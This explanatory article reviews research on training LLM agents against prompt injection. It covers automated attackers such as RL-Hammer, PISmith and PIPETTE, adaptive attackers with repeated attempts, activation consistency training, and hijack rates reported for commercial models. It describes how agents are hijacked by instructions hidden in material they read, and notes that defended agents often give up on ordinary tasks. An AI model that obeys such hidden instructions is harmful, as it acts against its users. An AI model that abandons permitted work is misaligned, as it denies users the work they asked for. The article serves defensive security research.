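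He and colleagues chose the 40 tasks because simple attacks had already hijacked the undefended Qwen3-4B on them, so the percentages probably overstate how often these agents would fail on ordinary tasks.

The supervised agents were hijacked less often, but they also finished fewer tasks. Llama-3.1-8B finished 40.21% of clean tasks before training and 15.46% after supervised training on RL-Hammer's attacks. An agent that abandons most tasks is hard to hijack, so a low hijack rate on its own is weak evidence of a good defence.

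### Many versions of a few techniques

The proposed explanation is that both tools found a few techniques that worked and then kept rewording them. Both tools encourage variety but measure it by differences in wording, so the attacker can earn the reward without finding a new technique. Training on thousands of such variants might fix a few weaknesses thoroughly and leave others untouched.

To test this, He and colleagues had a language model describe how each successful injection worked, leaving out the details of the task. They turned each description into a list of numbers and looked for 32 basic techniques that could be combined to reproduce the descriptions, by minimising

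½ ‖X − DΓ‖² + α · (sum of the absolute values in Γ).

X contains the descriptions, D contains the 32 techniques, and Γ gives the amount of each technique in each description. The last term favours explanations that use few techniques. Another language model then scored, from 0 to 1, how well these techniques explained attacks from outside the collection.

For Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's collection levelled off at about 0.20 early in its run, and PISmith's stagnated or declined. This fits the explanation, but nobody has compared the language model's scores with human judgements, and the outside attacks all came from one source.

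PIPETTE uses the same score to guide its own attacker. A successful injection earns an extra reward of 1 minus its score, so an injection that known techniques explain well, with a score of 0.9, earns 0.1, while one with a score of 0.2 earns 0.8. Failed injections earn no extra reward, so the attacker has no incentive to write nonsense that merely looks new. Because PIPETTE updates the list of techniques every 25 training steps, a new technique soon stops earning much. PIPETTE's collection reached a score of about 0.60, and agents trained on it had the lowest hijack rate in all four comparisons.

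PIPETTE's collection for Qwen3-4B was also the largest, with 8,299 injections, so the experiment does not separate the effects of variety and quantity. Training on equal numbers of attacks from each tool would have been a cleaner test. He et al. acknowledge the difference in size and do not claim that narrow coverage alone caused the weaker results.

### Teaching an agent to carry on

The second half of PIPETTE deals with agents that stop working when they see something suspicious. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a run under attack earns 1 if the agent finishes the user's task without obeying the attacker, and 0 otherwise. An agent that ignores the injection but gives up early earns 0, the same as one that was hijacked, so the reward doesn't distinguish between the two mistakes.

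PIPETTE trains the agent to check, before it acts, whether the latest material contains an instruction and whether each planned tool call serves the user's request. It also rewards individual tokens. Because the developer knows where the injection is during training, they can calculate each token's probability under two hints, one telling the agent to ignore the injection and the other telling it to follow it. The token's reward is the logarithm of the ratio of the first probability to the second. If a token has a probability of 0.6 with the first hint and 0.2 with the second, its reward is log 3, or about 1.1. If the probabilities are reversed, the reward is about −1.1. PIPETTE adjusts these values and adds them, with a small weight, to the reward for the whole run.

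Adding these parts one at a time shows what each contributes for Qwen3-4B under one attack:

| Training on PIPETTE's attacks | Hijacked | User's task finished under attack | Clean tasks finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.19% | 31.90% | 61.86% |
| Reward for the whole run only | 3.57% | 45.48% | 59.79% |
| With the two checks | 2.38% | 56.90% | 60.82% |
| With the token rewards too | 1.43% | 58.10% | 64.95% |

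Nearly all of the drop in hijacks comes from ordinary training on the varied collection. The two checks mostly help the agent finish its work under attack. The final gain on clean tasks is four tasks out of 97, too few to establish that the token rewards help there.

### Attackers who keep trying

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues reported in *The Attacker Moves Second* that published defences, including trained ones, fared far worse against adaptive attackers than in their own tests. He and colleagues therefore gave two automated attackers about 250 attempts at each of the 40 tasks, with feedback after every attempt. These are the hijack rates for the more successful attacker:

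| Model | Before PIPETTE | Earlier trained defence | PIPETTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.5% | 12.5% (Meta-SecAlign) | 2.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 70.0% | 30.0% (SecOPD) | 5.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 92.5% | not tested | 10.0% |

The three models were hijacked at very different rates before PIPETTE, so each model's result should be compared with its own starting rate. GPT-OSS-20B's developer had already trained it to prioritise trusted instructions, but it was still hijacked on 37 of the 40 tasks before PIPETTE and on four afterwards.

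Fixed attacks alone would not have revealed the difference between SecOPD and PIPETTE. On Qwen3.6-27B, both kept the average success rate of these attacks at about 0.5%, but the persistent attacker succeeded on 12 tasks against SecOPD and 2 against PIPETTE.

PIPETTE's results may still be too favourable. The attackers used a model with only 4 billion parameters, and their instructions contained nothing specific to PIPETTE. They adjusted to the agent's responses but were not designed around its two checks, unlike the adaptive attacks on image defences, which targeted particular transformations. He and colleagues also ran their attack tool only against the original agent and never trained a new attacker against the finished one, the step that exposed weaknesses in every defended Go program.

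### Training a model's internal state

Shah and colleagues did train new attackers against their finished models. Their defence, activation consistency training, starts with pairs of prompts that are identical except that one contains an injection. A frozen copy of the original model reads the clean prompt, and the model in training reads the other. Training minimises

the sum, over layers and positions, of ‖h(prompt with injection) − h₀(clean prompt)‖²,

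where h and h₀ are the internal activations of the two models. The positions are the last few tokens before the model starts to answer, usually about six, which are the same in both prompts. If the activations match there, the model begins its answer as though it had never read the injection.

The activation method resembles TRADES, which penalises an image classifier when an attack changes its output probabilities. Output consistency training is a closer equivalent of TRADES for language models. It teaches the model to give the same answer with an injection present as it gives without one. If the model reasons at length before answering, output consistency training has to train on hundreds or thousands of tokens per example, while the activation method needs only the few tokens before the answer.

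To test both methods, Shah and colleagues trained a separate attacker against each defended model. The attacker's goal was harmless: to make the model start its answer with a particular word. It had eight attempts per example, and one success was enough:

| Model | Fixed attacks, activation training | Trained attacker, no defence | Trained attacker, activation training | Trained attacker, output training |
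|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.2% | 100.0% | 63.0% | 80.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.7% | 96.3% | 59.3% | 94.4% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 34.2% | 90.9% | 49.5% | 42.6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 39.3% | 100.0% | 37.0% | 57.4% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 2.0% | 100.0% | 96.3% | 98.1% |

Activation training defended better than output training on four of the five models, though only slightly on Gemma, where another set of results in the paper gives 100% for both. The exception was Phi-4-reasoning, but output training cut that model's accuracy on a set of clean classification tasks from 69.6% to 6.7%.

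Neither method made these models secure. With activation training, Qwen3-8B resisted more than 99% of fixed attacks, but the trained attacker succeeded on most examples. The trained attacker's extra attempts explain only a little of this difference, since eight independent attempts with a 0.7% chance each would succeed at least once about 5% of the time. Against GPT-OSS-20B, the trained attacker did no better with eight attempts than the fixed attacks did on average with one, so it was probably far from the strongest attack possible. Activation training also lowered that model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 83.1% to 74.9%.

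These tests used single questions and answers, without tools. Shah and colleagues leave agents to future work, so the figures cannot be compared directly with PIPETTE's.

### Figures for deployed models

Commercial developers also use adversarial training. OpenAI trained an internal attacker called GPT-Red and used its injections to train GPT-5.6. According to The Decoder, GPT-Red was trained against defending models that improved alongside it, and it found successful attacks in 84% of test scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers.

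TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports results that OpenAI published on 3 August. GPT-Red's attacks succeeded against the model GPT-5.6 Sol about 0.05% of the time when sent directly through the chat. Attacks hidden in material that an agent reads succeeded 3.77% of the time. The 0.05% figure is weak evidence of general robustness, because GPT-Red also supplied attacks for the model's training. An image classifier trained on one-step attacks can likewise do very well against those attacks and fail against others.

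At a success rate of 3.77%, an attacker with 20 independent tries would hijack the agent at least once about 54% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, since some tasks are much easier to hijack than others, but an attacker who can plant text on many pages doesn't need a high success rate. OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", according to Fortune.

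Newer figures are less well documented. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) is a second-hand account of results that OpenAI reportedly published on 7 October 2026, in which GPT-6 Sol resisted 97.13% of attacks hidden in outside material. The improvement on GPT-5.6 is meaningful only if OpenAI used the same attacks for both models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model matched or outperformed its predecessor, Opus 5, on every prompt-injection test in the card.
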